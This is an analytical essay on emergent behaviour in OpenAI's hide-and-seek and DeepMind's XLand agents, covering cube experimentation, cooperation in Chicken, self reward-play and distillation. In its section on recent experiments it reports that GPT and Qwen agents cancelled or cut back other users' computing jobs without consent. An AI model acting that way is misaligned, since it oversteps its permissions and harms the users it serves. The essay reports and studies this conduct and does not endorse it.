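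The most interesting part is that the agent stops. At 50 seconds, about 525 steps remain, and if it kept shuffling, it would soon break up the row and lose much of the reward for those steps. But the agent never sees its reward, so it has to recognise for itself that the row is right.

Training had prepared it for this quite directly. Besides the policy and the value function, the network has a part that predicts whether each predicate in its own goal is true at that moment. During training the simulator supplied the right answers, and the network learned from its errors, much as an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. The policy receives these predictions as an input. An agent that can't see its reward therefore has something close to a home-made substitute for it. (How well the network represents success internally is a separate question, which the researchers studied with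 other methods.)

After 50 seconds the agent is in a rewarding state with more than half the episode left, so an accurate value estimate would be close to 100. Yet Stooke and colleagues write that, judging by its value prediction and internal state, the agent was "still clearly not content" when it stopped. *Building agents that know how to experiment* reports that the agent tries several arrangements until it finds one "it evaluates highly", but the plot doesn't support that wording. Perhaps the predicate predictions were enough to keep the agent still while the value estimate lagged. The agent may also have stopped for some unrelated reason and been lucky, which a single episode can't rule out.

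Results from a different hand-written task make luck less likely as a general explanation. In this task, the agent has to keep a sphere from reaching the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fifth-generation agent throws the sphere up the slope and blocks it with its body. It often manages to trap the sphere against a wall, then stays put and scores for the rest of the episode. The fourth-generation agent only lifts and drops the sphere repeatedly, collecting reward for the brief moments when it is falling. The later agent thus seems to hold on to rewarding states in more than one situation, although the researchers don't give a figure for how often it traps the sphere.

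### Experimenting or shuffling?

DeepMind described the behaviour with the cubes as a generic form of trial-and-error experimentation. That could mean two rather different things.

In directed experimentation, the agent uses the result of each attempt to choose the next. For example, it sees that the black and yellow cubes are too close, so it moves one of them and leaves the purple cube where it is. In shuffling with a stopping rule, the agent pushes the cubes around regardless of what has already failed, and stops when a learned detector registers success. Both produce attempts followed by a success, so both look like experimentation to someone watching a video.

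The episode fits shuffling better. At 10 seconds, with all the cubes together, the agent only had to carry the black cube round to the far side of the purple one, but it took another 40 seconds to reach the solution. Stooke and colleagues' own account is close to the deflationary reading. They write that the agent "stumbles upon" the answer, and suggest that playing with objects and checking the result may be a fallback for when it can't work out what to do.

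The agent's eventual success is also weak evidence against random shuffling. The one-in-2,500 figure applies to cubes scattered over the whole room, but the agent had gathered them within 10 seconds. Once the black and yellow cubes are both within a metre of the purple one, a random placement has a 41% chance of solving the puzzle, as calculated above. An agent that kept dropping them there at random would need between two and three attempts on average. In practice, cubes bump into each other and an agent may tend to leave them bunched up, so the true chance could be much lower. Even so, random shuffling could plausibly solve this puzzle within a minute.

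The training method gives another reason for caution. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a guide for non-specialists, explains that the learning algorithm is *model-free*, meaning that no part of it directly predicts what will happen next in the world, though agents trained this way can still look as if they are predicting things. OpenAI's Dota players seemed to anticipate their opponents because they had met so many similar situations. Similarly, an XLand agent might move a cube after a failed attempt because moving cubes had often led to reward in similar scenes, without any expectation about where the cube should go. The agent may still have had such an expectation, since a network with memory can learn to do more than its training algorithm specifies, but we should have evidence before assuming that it did.

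Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving a personal view in *Building agents that know how to experiment*, thought the agents had learned general strategies for solving a particular class of games, and rejected the broader claim that they had learned general strategies for solving problems. This view is compatible with either account of the cubes, because a directed strategy can still work only in XLand, and shuffling might work in many other places.

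Several measurements would help settle whether the agent's attempts were directed. The most basic is how often, and how quickly, the agent solves the same puzzle in a thousand different rooms. The results would mean little without a control, which should be a program that gathers the cubes as competently as the agent does, places them at random near one another, and stops when the simulator confirms success. If the trained agent needed no fewer attempts than that program, there would be no reason to call its attempts directed. An agent that presses buttons at random would be too weak a control, because it would hardly ever gather the cubes, and beating it would show only that the trained agent can pick things up.

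How often the agent repeats failed arrangements would be even more revealing. An agent that learns from its attempts should seldom return to an arrangement that has just failed, while a shuffler would do so about as often as chance predicts. The researchers could also have wiped the agent's memory halfway through the puzzle, as they did in the test with changing goals. A directed experimenter would then start repeating its mistakes, but a shuffler would be unaffected because it doesn't use its past attempts.

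Stooke and colleagues report none of these measurements for the three episodes. They could have made them, since they ran 1,000 episodes for every pairing of saved agents when testing how agents treat one another. The puzzle also doesn't test whether the agent has a sense of what to experiment on, which a good experimenter needs. Only three cubes were within reach and the goal named all three, so the agent could hardly have chosen the wrong objects.

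In a stricter sense, an experiment is a way to find out something that observation alone won't reveal, and the cube puzzle doesn't require one. The agent could read its full goal and the physics was the same as in training, so it was missing an arrangement of cubes rather than a fact about them. The important thing XLand hides from players is what the other players are trying to do. In one hand-written task, the agent has to get another player onto a particular floor, and that player is programmed to follow the agent everywhere. The agent could discover this by walking a short distance and looking back. According to Stooke and colleagues, experimenting on the other player was the only way to succeed, and their agent did not do it.

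## Did the agents cooperate?

Hiders on a team all receive the same reward, so no hider can increase its own by reducing a teammate's. Each XLand player has its own goal and reward, and what helps one player may hurt the other. People use "cooperation" for both situations, but hiders only have to coordinate, while an XLand player may have to pass up reward it could have had. That would be more surprising in an agent that learned only from its own reward.

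### Hiders with one reward between them

Because one visible hider costs the whole team a point, teamwork pays directly. Suppose each of $n$ hiders finds its own hiding place and stays out of sight 90% of the time, independently of the others. The average reward per step is then

$$2 \times 0.9^n - 1$$

which is 0.8 for a lone hider, 0.46 for a team of three and 0.06 for a team of six. If the three hiders stand behind the same locked boxes instead, a seeker sees either all of them or none, and the average goes back up to 0.8. (The 90% is invented for the example.) A hider that helps to finish a shared fort is raising its own reward. When Baker and colleagues enlarged the team to between four and six hiders, the hiders' reward fell gradually.

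Seekers also share a reward, but they need each other less. The whole team earns the point when any seeker sees a hider, wherever the other seekers are.

A shared reward usually encourages free-riding, because an idle hider receives as much as an active one. In the reported runs, however, the same network controlled every hider, so training could not make one idle while the others worked, except where their situations differed. A policy of idling in every situation would have lost to the seekers.

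Baker and colleagues measured the division of labour by counting locked boxes. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The middle columns of this table give each team's total and the share per hider, as multiples of a lone hider's total.

| Hiders | Boxes locked by the team | Boxes per hider | Team total if hiders ignored each other |
|---|---|---|---|
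| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.45 | 1.31 |

Each hider in a team of three locks less than half as many boxes as a lone hider. This could be a sign of good teamwork, with one hider locking boxes while another deals with a ramp. But the hiders could also be getting in each other's way or running out of boxes worth locking.

The last column shows that the totals are weak evidence about whether the hiders coordinated. It assumes that each hider locks a random three quarters of the boxes and ignores its teammates, so two hiders often choose the same box. Together, two such hiders would lock $1 - 0.25^2$, or about 94%, of the boxes, which is 25% more than one hider would. Three would lock 31% more than one. The three quarters is a guess, chosen to match the figure for two hiders, and real hiders surely don't pick boxes at random. But the model also comes close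 to the figure for three hiders, even though it includes no coordination.

The actions of individual hiders are better evidence of cooperation. Baker and colleagues also ran a simpler version of the game, the "quadrant" environment, in which fixed walls form a single room in one corner. In one game they illustrate, one hider fetches the ramp, and another passes a box to its teammate. Passing is a more convincing sign of teamwork than a high box count, because a hider that lets go of a box gains nothing from it unless a teammate uses it. Passing presumably also saves time, since neither hider has to make the whole trip.

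The hiders can't send messages, so each acts only on what it sees and remembers. A hider might pass a box to a teammate near a doorway because it has learned that the teammate will move it the rest of the way, or because it has learned that having a box near a doorway helps, whether or not a teammate is there. Researchers could tell the difference by removing the teammate or replacing it with one that never moves. A hider that was relying on its teammate should then move the box the rest of the way itself.

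The hiders may also have learned to work only with copies of themselves, not with other agents. Agents that always train with copies can settle on conventions that other agents don't share. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) showed this with a very small game in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. A red agent and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. One pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another pair learns the reverse. Both pairs play perfectly, but if a researcher puts the red agent from one pair with the blue agent from the other, they will often head for the same square, and neither has had any reason to learn what to do when that happens.

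Jha and colleagues found a remedy that still trained each agent with a copy of itself but changed the starting positions and the green squares in every episode. A fixed convention such as "red goes up" doesn't work when the squares keep moving, so the agents had to learn something more general. With unfamiliar partners on a layout kept out of training, they scored 0.931, where perfect play scores 0.955. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked with randomly generated kitchens, people who played with the agents rated those trained this way as more cooperative than those trained by the other methods.

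This is weak evidence that the hiders' teamwork would carry over to teammates they hadn't trained with, since the rooms, boxes and ramps in hide-and-seek also changed from game to game. To test this directly, researchers could put hiders from separate training runs on the same team and count how often their fort keeps the seekers out.

### XLand players with goals of their own

XLand's games range from those in which the players' interests coincide to those in which they conflict. Stooke and colleagues measure a game's cooperativeness by taking all the combinations of true and false predicates that reward at least one player and calculating the fraction that reward everyone. If both players want the yellow pyramid near the yellow sphere, the fraction is 1. In hide-and-seek it is 0. If one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and the other wants to be near a yellow pyramid, three of the four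 combinations reward at least one player and one rewards both, so the fraction is one third.

An agent can earn reward in a fully cooperative game without teamwork. In one of the hand-written tasks, both players want the same five objects gathered in one place. The agent earns reward in this task, but one player could do all the carrying.

To study how the agents behave toward each other, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 checkpoints of a fifth-generation agent, 10 billion training steps apart. They had every checkpoint play itself and every other checkpoint, in both roles, which makes $13^2 = 169$ pairings. The agent had never met any of these checkpoints in training, where its co-players were a player that never moves, a player that moves at random, and the best agents of earlier generations.

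The game for studying conflict avoidance has a purple sphere and a yellow sphere. One player scores if either sphere is on an orange floor. The other scores only if the yellow sphere is on a grey floor. Both can score at once if the first player takes the purple sphere. The target floors are in view from the start, and the two spheres are equally far away, so distance gives no reason to prefer either sphere.

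Each pairing played 1,000 episodes. The more training the choosing agent had, the more often it went for the purple sphere, though its score did not necessarily improve. When the agent played a copy of itself, it avoided the fight more often as training went on, but its score stayed about the same. The earliest checkpoint kept fighting for the yellow sphere, and its score fell as its opponents became better trained.

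Reward-seeking can explain all of this. Struggling over the yellow sphere can increase an agent's reward against a weak opponent but reduce it against a strong one. If the agent and its copy improve together, avoiding the struggle may only keep the score level, when it would otherwise have fallen as it did for the earliest checkpoint.

The experiment may not even show avoidance. All the episodes took place in one world, and the contested sphere was always yellow. An agent that had come to prefer purple spheres, or the side of the room where the purple one lay, would produce the same rising curve. Repeating the same room 1,000 times can't rule out such a preference. Swapping the colours would help, as would checking whether the agent still prefers the purple sphere when the other player stands still. The timing would be informative too, because an agent can't read the other player's goal and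 can only learn that the yellow sphere is contested by watching the other player go for it.

### The game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, they crash, which is worse for both. Stooke and colleagues built an XLand version with these payoffs. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the player choosing the row.

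| | Other player cooperates | Other player dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Dominate** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

This time the pairings played in 1,000 different worlds, so the results don't depend on a single room. Agents tended to dominate checkpoints saved very early in training, and an agent playing a copy of itself cooperated more as training went on. Summarising this as "cooperates with equals, dominates the weak" would make it sound like a social attitude.

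The payoffs allow a test of whether the pattern needs one. Let $p$ be the chance that the other player cooperates. Cooperating earns 1 whatever the other player does. Dominating earns

$$2p + 0 \times (1 - p) = 2p$$

so it pays only if $p$ is more than one half. A player that cares only about its own payoff should dominate opponents that usually give way and cooperate with opponents that usually don't.

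This explains how the agents treat early checkpoints, if those checkpoints usually give way. It explains less well how they treat copies of themselves. Once an agent's copy cooperates more than half the time, the agent would do better by dominating it, so pure reward-seeking should keep cooperation at about one half. A rate well above that would be hard to explain if the numbers in the table were the rewards the agents received.

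An XLand player earns a reward of at most 1 per step, however many of its options it satisfies. The 2 in the table means that a dominating player has two ways to meet its goal, which may make the goal easier to reach but doesn't double the reward.

The goals themselves suggest a much simpler explanation. A player's cooperative option requires the other player to see a yellow pyramid, so whether the player can satisfy it depends on where its opponent is looking. Both of its dominating options require the player to see the pyramid while the other player does not, so two players can't both dominate. Each option also has a condition about which other objects are in view of each other.

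Now imagine players that take no notice of each other. One looks at the pyramid a fraction $a$ of the time and its opponent a fraction $b$, independently, and the conditions on the other objects always hold. The first player satisfies its cooperative option a fraction $b$ of the time and a dominating option a fraction $a(1-b)$ of the time. Of all the steps on which it earns reward, the cooperative share is

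$$\frac{b}{b + a(1-b)}$$

Suppose an early checkpoint looks at the pyramid 20% of the time and a late one looks at it 80% of the time. Two copies of the early checkpoint then get 56% of their rewarded steps from cooperation, and two copies of the late one get 83%. When the late checkpoint plays the early one, only 24% of the late checkpoint's rewarded steps come from cooperation. Both reported trends therefore appear even though neither player reacts to the other.

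The 20% and 80% are invented, and the calculation assumes that Stooke and colleagues counted an agent as cooperating when it satisfied its cooperative option. That seems likely, since they sorted the options into cooperating and dominating ones. Later checkpoints are also plausibly better at keeping a pyramid in view. When the same 13 checkpoints played hide-and-seek, the later ones were better seekers, and a seeker scores by keeping the other player in view.

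Stooke and colleagues offered a simple explanation, that cooperation takes two capable players and is perhaps harder with a less capable one. The calculation is consistent with this, but the capability involved may be no more than finding a pyramid and looking at it. DeepMind was rightly cautious in writing that the agents "appear to exhibit more cooperative behaviour" with copies of themselves. Showing that an agent was responding to its opponent would require controlling where the opponent looked and checking whether the agent's behaviour changed. The same agent failed to lead a follower to a target floor, which is a reason not to assume that its behaviour would change.

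### Cooperation in more recent experiments

Agents that care only about their own reward can learn to cooperate, and newer work shows more clearly when they do. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds. In any single round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

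Their agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed players. Each fixed player was defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of player they were facing, and they learned to cooperate. They ended up defecting against each other if they either trained only with another learner or were told the opponent's identity at the start.

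Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to mutual extortion. An agent that meets many unlabelled opponents learns to work out during the game what sort of player it faces and to adjust, which makes it open to extortion. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to play in a way that made cooperating the first agent's best response, while keeping more than its own share of the payoff. When two such extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation and both ended up cooperating, though neither ever had a reason to care about the other's reward.

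XLand's training had some of these ingredients. The agents met a variety of co-players, couldn't see their goals, and had a memory they could use to adjust to them. However, those co-players were fixed policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained only against fixed players adapted to its opponent and could be exploited, and cooperation emerged only when training also included other learners. Chicken is a different game, so the comparison is loose, but it gives another reason to consider skill or adaptation as explanations for the XLand results before a disposition to cooperate.

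If capability were the main obstacle, today's much more capable agents should cooperate well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with language-model agents in four simulated settings where several users' requests compete for one resource. It compared a single coordinator acting for all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It used tasks in which each request was within the models' abilities, so that failures would reflect poor coordination.

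In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64%. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, teams achieved 12% and a single coordinator 32%.

Larger teams also did less. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the average number of active agents fell from between two and three to fewer than two. Judging by the number of boxes locked, each hider also did less in a bigger team, but the team's total still rose. Unlike the language-model agents, the hiders shared a reward and had hundreds of millions of games in which to learn from it.

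Considerate behaviour did not always coincide with good results. Opus 5 agents never cancelled or cut back another user's job without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, and episodes with such interference usually scored higher than those without it. Similarly, in the Chicken table, the players' combined payoff is 3 when one dominates and the other gives way, but 2 when both cooperate.

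Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead agent to the Claude teams. They gave it no jobs of its own and told it to direct the other agents and rank the jobs by value. With this lead agent, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single coordinator. The other agents had already been able to do the work, but none had taken responsibility for the shared budget.

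## Were these behaviours really unrewarded?

The rewards the agents were earning explain much of their apparent cooperation, and we need to check whether they also explain the forts and experiments. Calling a behaviour "unrewarded" can mean that the reward formula has no term for it, or that it brings the agent no extra reward. Fort building could not have been unrewarded in the second sense, because a routine that takes dozens of well-ordered steps and gains nothing would not last through millions of games of training.

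### The hide-and-seek score

In the main game, agents aren't directly rewarded or penalised for anything they do with objects. In the simpler quadrant version, they also lose points if they take an object out of the arena. That penalty doesn't encourage building, but it does discourage agents from dealing with a ramp by getting rid of it.

Building a fort is still rewarded, since a hider behind locked boxes can finish up to 288 points ahead of one in plain view. Baker and colleagues never denied this. They contrasted hide-and-seek with earlier experiments in which researchers had explicitly rewarded agents for using tools, and wrote that their own agents "implicitly create this incentive" by competing. As the seekers improved, moving boxes became worthwhile for the hiders, without OpenAI having to change the scoring.

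A direct reward for building is harder to define than it sounds. OpenAI wrote one for a separate test called Shelter Construction, where a lone agent must build a shelter around a cylinder using three long boxes and five square ones. The simulator sends 100 rays from the walls of the room towards the cylinder, and at each step the agent loses 0.001 points for every ray that hits the cylinder. The agent therefore loses up to 0.1 points a step, or 15 over the 150-step episode, if the cylinder is exposed, and nothing if it is completely enclosed.

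That formula doesn't mention boxes either. It measures lines of sight, as the hide-and-seek score does. It rewards building because the cylinder can't move, so putting boxes around it is practically the only way to improve the score. A hider, by contrast, can also run or duck behind an existing wall. The main difference between OpenAI's rewarded shelter and its "unrewarded" one is how many other ways the agent can earn the same points.

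### What OpenAI supplied

OpenAI also made building much easier than it would be for a real robot. Grabbing and locking each take a single on-off action, so no agent has to learn how to grip. The ramps come ready-made, and some of the boxes are long enough to serve as walls. Because the policy receives objects as numbers, it doesn't have to learn to recognise a box. The agents can also see how much of the preparation phase is left.

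Baker and colleagues found that some of these choices, such as changing the minimum number of long boxes or giving each agent its own lock in place of the team's shared one, could drastically increase the amount of play the agents needed in order to learn. Neither of these changed the reward formula. The choice of objects and actions therefore steered the agents towards forts, much as an extra reward term might have done.

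The best reason to think the claim that these behaviours were unrewarded is uninformative is that almost everything a reinforcement learning agent does on the way to its goal is unrewarded in the same sense. A chess program trained only on wins and losses gets no points for castling, but nobody finds it remarkable when the program castles. The hiders in hide-and-seek also had plenty to work with, including boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place.

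### Why the claim still says something

OpenAI also trained agents that did earn reward for moving boxes. It used *count-based exploration*, a method in which the program counts how often an agent has reached each situation and rewards it for reaching rare ones. The reward was

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the count for the current situation. A first visit earns 0.1 and a hundredth visit 0.01. In one version, the program defined a situation only by where the boxes were on the floor, so the agent could keep earning well only by moving boxes to new places.

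The agents moved the boxes a lot, but OpenAI described the movement as "seemingly undirected" and contrasted it with the shelters that hiders build. When the program counted more detail, such as the boxes' rotation and velocity, the agents moved the boxes much less.

A lone agent has nobody to hide from and so no use for a fort, which makes this an unfair comparison between two ways of producing one. But it does show that an agent with boxes to move, and a reason to move them, doesn't build a fort by default. The hiders built forts because there were seekers to hide from. When the rules changed, hiders used the same sort of equipment for other purposes, such as walling in the seekers to protect food.

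Rewarding a behaviour isn't always enough to produce it, either. In another variant, hiders could earn extra points by eating a food pellet while they were all out of sight. Each time they ate it, a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square, so the best plan was to build a fort around the whole square. When each side of the square was a sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to do this after about 15 billion samples of play. At a fifth, they needed about 45 billion. At a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves, even though OpenAI had chosen a reward that made a large one worthwhile.

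So it does matter that nobody specified how the hiders should hide. Someone who read only the reward formula couldn't tell whether they would run, build or do something else. Someone who also read the list of objects and actions could reasonably guess that the hiders would build forts, as OpenAI's team did, but would probably not predict box surfing. The drawback of leaving the means open was that the agents needed a lot of experience, which Baker and colleagues thought was probably because the reward was "not directly aligned" with the behaviour that resulted.

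OpenAI's announcement went a little further and said that agents had no direct incentive to explore. The score gave them none, but the training settings also include an *entropy coefficient* of 0.01. In PPO, this normally sets the size of a small bonus for choosing actions more randomly. The bonus encourages variety of every kind, whether or not it involves boxes, so it hardly weakens the claim about forts. It does mean that training encouraged some of the agents' early fumbling.

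### Self reward-play in XLand

XLand's goals often involve objects, so agents there can be rewarded for moving a cube. The behaviour that needs checking is experimentation, the habit of trying one arrangement after another until the goal is met. The final agents received no reward for trying arrangements, but they partly copied the behaviour of earlier agents, whose reward came closer to encouraging experimentation.

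DeepMind trained five generations of agents one after another and used self reward-play in the first two. Under this objective, an agent earns a point when it meets its goal, another when it undoes the goal, another when it meets it again, and so on. In symbols,

$$r_t^{\text{srp}} = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, 1 if the goal is met at step $t$ and 0 if it isn't. The difference is zero as long as nothing changes and 1 whenever the goal switches between met and unmet.

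The two rewards favour very different behaviour over a 900-step episode:

| What the agent does | Ordinary reward | Self reward-play |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the goal at step 200 and keeps it met | about 700 | 1 |
| Meets it at step 200, undoes it at step 260, then does nothing | 60 | 2 |
| Switches it every 60 steps from step 200 onwards | 360 | 12 |

These totals leave out discounting. Unusually, Stooke and colleagues set the discount factor to zero at each switch, so an action gets no credit for anything after the next one. If the next switch is $n$ steps away, the agent values it at about $0.99^n$, which is 0.82 for 20 steps and 0.55 for 60. The agent learns to bring about the next switch as soon as possible and has no reason to plan beyond it.

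This looks like a strange thing to want from an agent, but it solves a problem that the ordinary reward creates. The policy never receives its reward as an input, so an agent that isn't sure whether it has met its goal takes a risk by touching anything. Let $q$ be the chance that the goal is already met. Suppose that rearranging the objects would certainly spoil a met goal and has a chance $s$ of achieving an unmet one. With the ordinary reward, one attempt at rearranging beats doing nothing only if

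$$(1-q)\,s > q$$

If $s$ is 5%, the agent should leave everything alone once $q$ reaches about 4.8%. Under self reward-play, doing nothing earns nothing, while rearranging earns $q + (1-q)s$ on average. With $q$ at 20%, that comes to 0.24, and it is never worse than standing still. (The probabilities are invented, and the example ignores the time that rearranging takes.)

Stooke and colleagues give the same reason, that the ordinary reward discourages an agent from interacting with the world because the agent might lose a reward it cannot see. Their measurements of *participation*, the share of tasks in which an agent reaches a rewarded state at least once, fit this explanation. Agents trained from scratch with self reward-play and the automatic task filter reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing self reward-play, its zero discount alone, or the filter lowered participation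 significantly. Agents trained without any of these learned nothing useful.

Self reward-play also had a drawback, as one would expect from the table. The best agent after two generations could reach rewarded states but was poor at staying in them. Its participation was 91%, but in a tenth of the test tasks it scored no more than 23% of what the best players known to DeepMind could achieve. The corresponding figures for the final agent were 95% and 82%.

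### From the second generation to the fifth

DeepMind switched to the ordinary reward in the third generation. Each new generation still started by imitating the best agent of the one before.

| Generation | Reward in training | Agent it imitated at first | How DeepMind chose its best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self reward-play | none | Participation |
| 2 | Self reward-play | Best of generation 1 | Participation |
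| 3 | Ordinary | Best of generation 2 | Score on its weaker tasks |
| 4 | Ordinary | Best of generation 3 | Score on its weaker tasks |
| 5 | Ordinary | Best of generation 4 | Score on its weaker tasks |

Training one agent partly to imitate another is called *distillation*. The new agent, or student, plays the game. At each step, training compares the student's action probabilities with those of the earlier agent, the teacher, and penalises the difference. Stooke and colleagues used a variant they call exploration distillation, with the penalty

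$$4\,(1 - r_{t-1})\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the student's policy, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, with zero meaning they match. If the teacher has an 80% chance of grabbing a cube and the student has a 50% chance, the divergence is 0.19, and multiplying by 4 gives a penalty of 0.77.

The factor $(1 - r_{t-1})$ cancels the penalty whenever the agent earned reward on the previous step. The student is therefore penalised for departing from its teacher only while the goal is unmet. Stooke and colleagues explained that they wanted the teacher to help the student explore, but did not want the student to replicate the teacher.

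The imitation lasted for the first 4 billion steps of each generation, which is 2% of the 200 billion training steps DeepMind reports for a final-generation agent.

### Did the habit pass down?

This training could have passed on a habit of rearranging objects until the goal is met. That is an inference from the method, and Stooke and colleagues do not report it as a finding. They suggest that the experimentation in the cube puzzle may result from open-ended learning in general.

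Second-generation agents had earned all their reward by changing things until the status of their goal switched. Third-generation agents learned to copy them, but only while the goal was unmet. In the cube puzzle, the agent's goal is unmet for the first 50 seconds. Self reward-play can't explain why the final agent then leaves the cubes alone, since it would have rewarded the agent for breaking up the row. The ordinary reward, which every agent from the third generation onwards had trained on, can explain it. One would expect this combination to produce an agent that moves things around until the goal is met and then stops.

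DeepMind's announcement describes its agents as "changing the state of the world until they've achieved a rewarding state". This nearly describes half of self reward-play, but the announcement doesn't mention that the agents' predecessors had trained on such an objective.

The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere on the slope. This looks like a leftover of the habit, because it kept switching the goal between met and unmet. But the agent also earned a little ordinary reward each time the sphere fell, and it may have found no better way to earn reward.

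A serious objection to the whole inference is that the two rewards mostly favour the same actions while the goal is unmet. An agent trained with self reward-play values success in $n$ steps at $0.99^n$, while one trained with the ordinary reward values it at about $100 \times 0.99^n$ if it can then keep the goal met for long enough. Multiplying every option by 100 doesn't change which is best. A teacher trained on the ordinary reward might therefore have shown its student the same rearranging if it had explored as widely. In that case, self reward-play only helped the agents learn sooner.

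The two rewards favour different actions when success is brief. Self reward-play gives the same reward whether a cube comes to rest at its target or flies past and meets the goal for a single step, while the ordinary reward is far higher if the cube comes to rest. An agent that inherited a habit from self reward-play should therefore favour quick, careless methods such as throwing. The agent in the ramp test did throw objects, but that is a single episode and throwing has other explanations.

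The amount of later training is another reason for doubt. The final agent spent 98% of its steps without a teacher, and the ordinary reward would have gradually removed any habit that lost it points in training. The reward would have had less effect on the agent's behaviour in situations that seldom or never arose in training, which the probe tasks were designed to create.

DeepMind could easily have tested whether the habit began with self reward-play, using agents it had already trained. If so, the best second-generation agent should shuffle the cubes at least as persistently as the final one and break up the row soon after completing it.

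A proper test would require training three new sets of agents. The first would go through the same five generations as before. The second would use the ordinary reward from the beginning, with enough extra training in the first two generations to raise participation to the same 91%. Otherwise, it might experiment less merely because it was less capable. The third would keep self reward-play in the first two generations but start the third generation without a teacher. Researchers would then give the final agents from each set the cube puzzle in a thousand rooms and count how often they moved a cube before succeeding.

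If all three sets rearranged the cubes equally often, self reward-play would only have sped up learning. If only the first set did, DeepMind would in effect have rewarded an early form of the behaviour and then copied it into later agents. Even then, the final agents' reward would have contained no term for rearranging cubes.

### An agent that gains from experimenting

A later DeepMind agent learned to experiment without self reward-play at any stage. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes the Adaptive Agent (AdA), which trained in an extended version of XLand. AdA also began by imitating a teacher, but the researchers trained that teacher with the same method as AdA and without the *shaping rewards* (extra rewards meant to guide learning) of earlier work. This is good evidence that agents in a world like XLand can learn to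 experiment without self reward-play.

AdA had a different reason to experiment. The rules for how objects in its worlds react with one another change from task to task, and the agent often can't see them. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube may appear. In the task Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it.

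An episode consists of one to six trials of the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. AdA also receives its previous reward and the number of trials remaining as inputs, so it can tell whether an attempt has worked and how many more chances it has.

Repeated trials make an early experiment worthwhile even if it earns nothing at the time. Suppose AdA knows a safe method that earns 100 points per trial. It could instead spend the whole first trial testing an alternative, which has a 50% chance of revealing a method worth 250 points per trial. If the test fails, AdA goes back to the safe method. Over $k$ trials, the safe method earns $100k$ and the experiment earns an average of

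$$(k-1)\,(0.5 \times 250 + 0.5 \times 100) = 175\,(k-1)$$

With a single trial, the experiment earns nothing and the safe method 100. With three trials, the experiment is ahead by 350 to 300, and with six by 875 to 600. (The points are invented, and the example again leaves out discounting.)

The calculation works only if actions in the first trial get credit for reward in later ones. Bauer and colleagues therefore kept the discount factor above zero at the boundaries between trials. In self reward-play, actions before a switch got no credit for reward after it, so agents had a reason to change things quickly but no reason to find out something that would be useful later.

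AdA's training also discouraged indiscriminate shuffling. Bauer and colleagues added dead-end rules, which use up objects and can make the task impossible for the rest of the trial, so that agents would learn not to trigger every rule they could. In the cube puzzle, by contrast, an agent that makes a bad arrangement loses only the time it takes to move the cubes again.

As with fort-building, the reward has no term for investigating. AdA earns a point only for each step on which its goal is met. But its designers built the episodes so that investigating would lead to more points, and they presented this as the purpose of the method. With more trials, AdA did better on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks. In early trials it tried different combinations of objects, and once it had found one that worked, it repeated that combination more efficiently.

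AdA shows how closely learned experimentation can match what training rewards. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials, while agents trained on up to 24 kept improving in episodes that lasted more than half an hour. AdA also failed Spacer Tool, a task that people could solve and that requires using one object as a tool to move another. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so training almost never rewarded AdA for learning to handle them. These results don't settle where the 2021 agents' behaviour came from, because those agents had no repeated trials and couldn't see their reward.

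## How were the behaviours identified, and do the descriptions hold?

Whether an agent built a fort, used a tool or ran an experiment depends on how people describe its movements, unlike its reward function, which anyone can read. OpenAI's team watched games and used simple statistics about boxes and ramps. DeepMind's team watched episodes too, but also wrote tasks to bring out particular behaviours and examined the activity inside the agent's network.

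### Boxes moved and boxes locked

Baker and colleagues measured the furthest any box or ramp moved in a game, and counted the locked objects at the end of the preparation phase and at the end of the game. They plotted averages over three training runs. Several of the new strategies changed these numbers.

| New strategy | Change in the statistics |
|---|---|
| Fort building | Boxes move much more in the preparation phase, and hiders lock more of them |
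| Ramp use | Ramps move more after the preparation phase |
| Box surfing | Boxes move slightly more after the preparation phase |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock more boxes in the preparation phase |

The statistics show when the agents' behaviour changed, and they don't depend on anyone selecting interesting games. They show much less about what the agents were doing. Dragging a box five metres into a doorway counts the same as dragging it five metres out, and three locked boxes count the same whether they surround the hiders or stand in a corner. Nobody could have worked out from a slight rise in box movement that seekers were riding on boxes.

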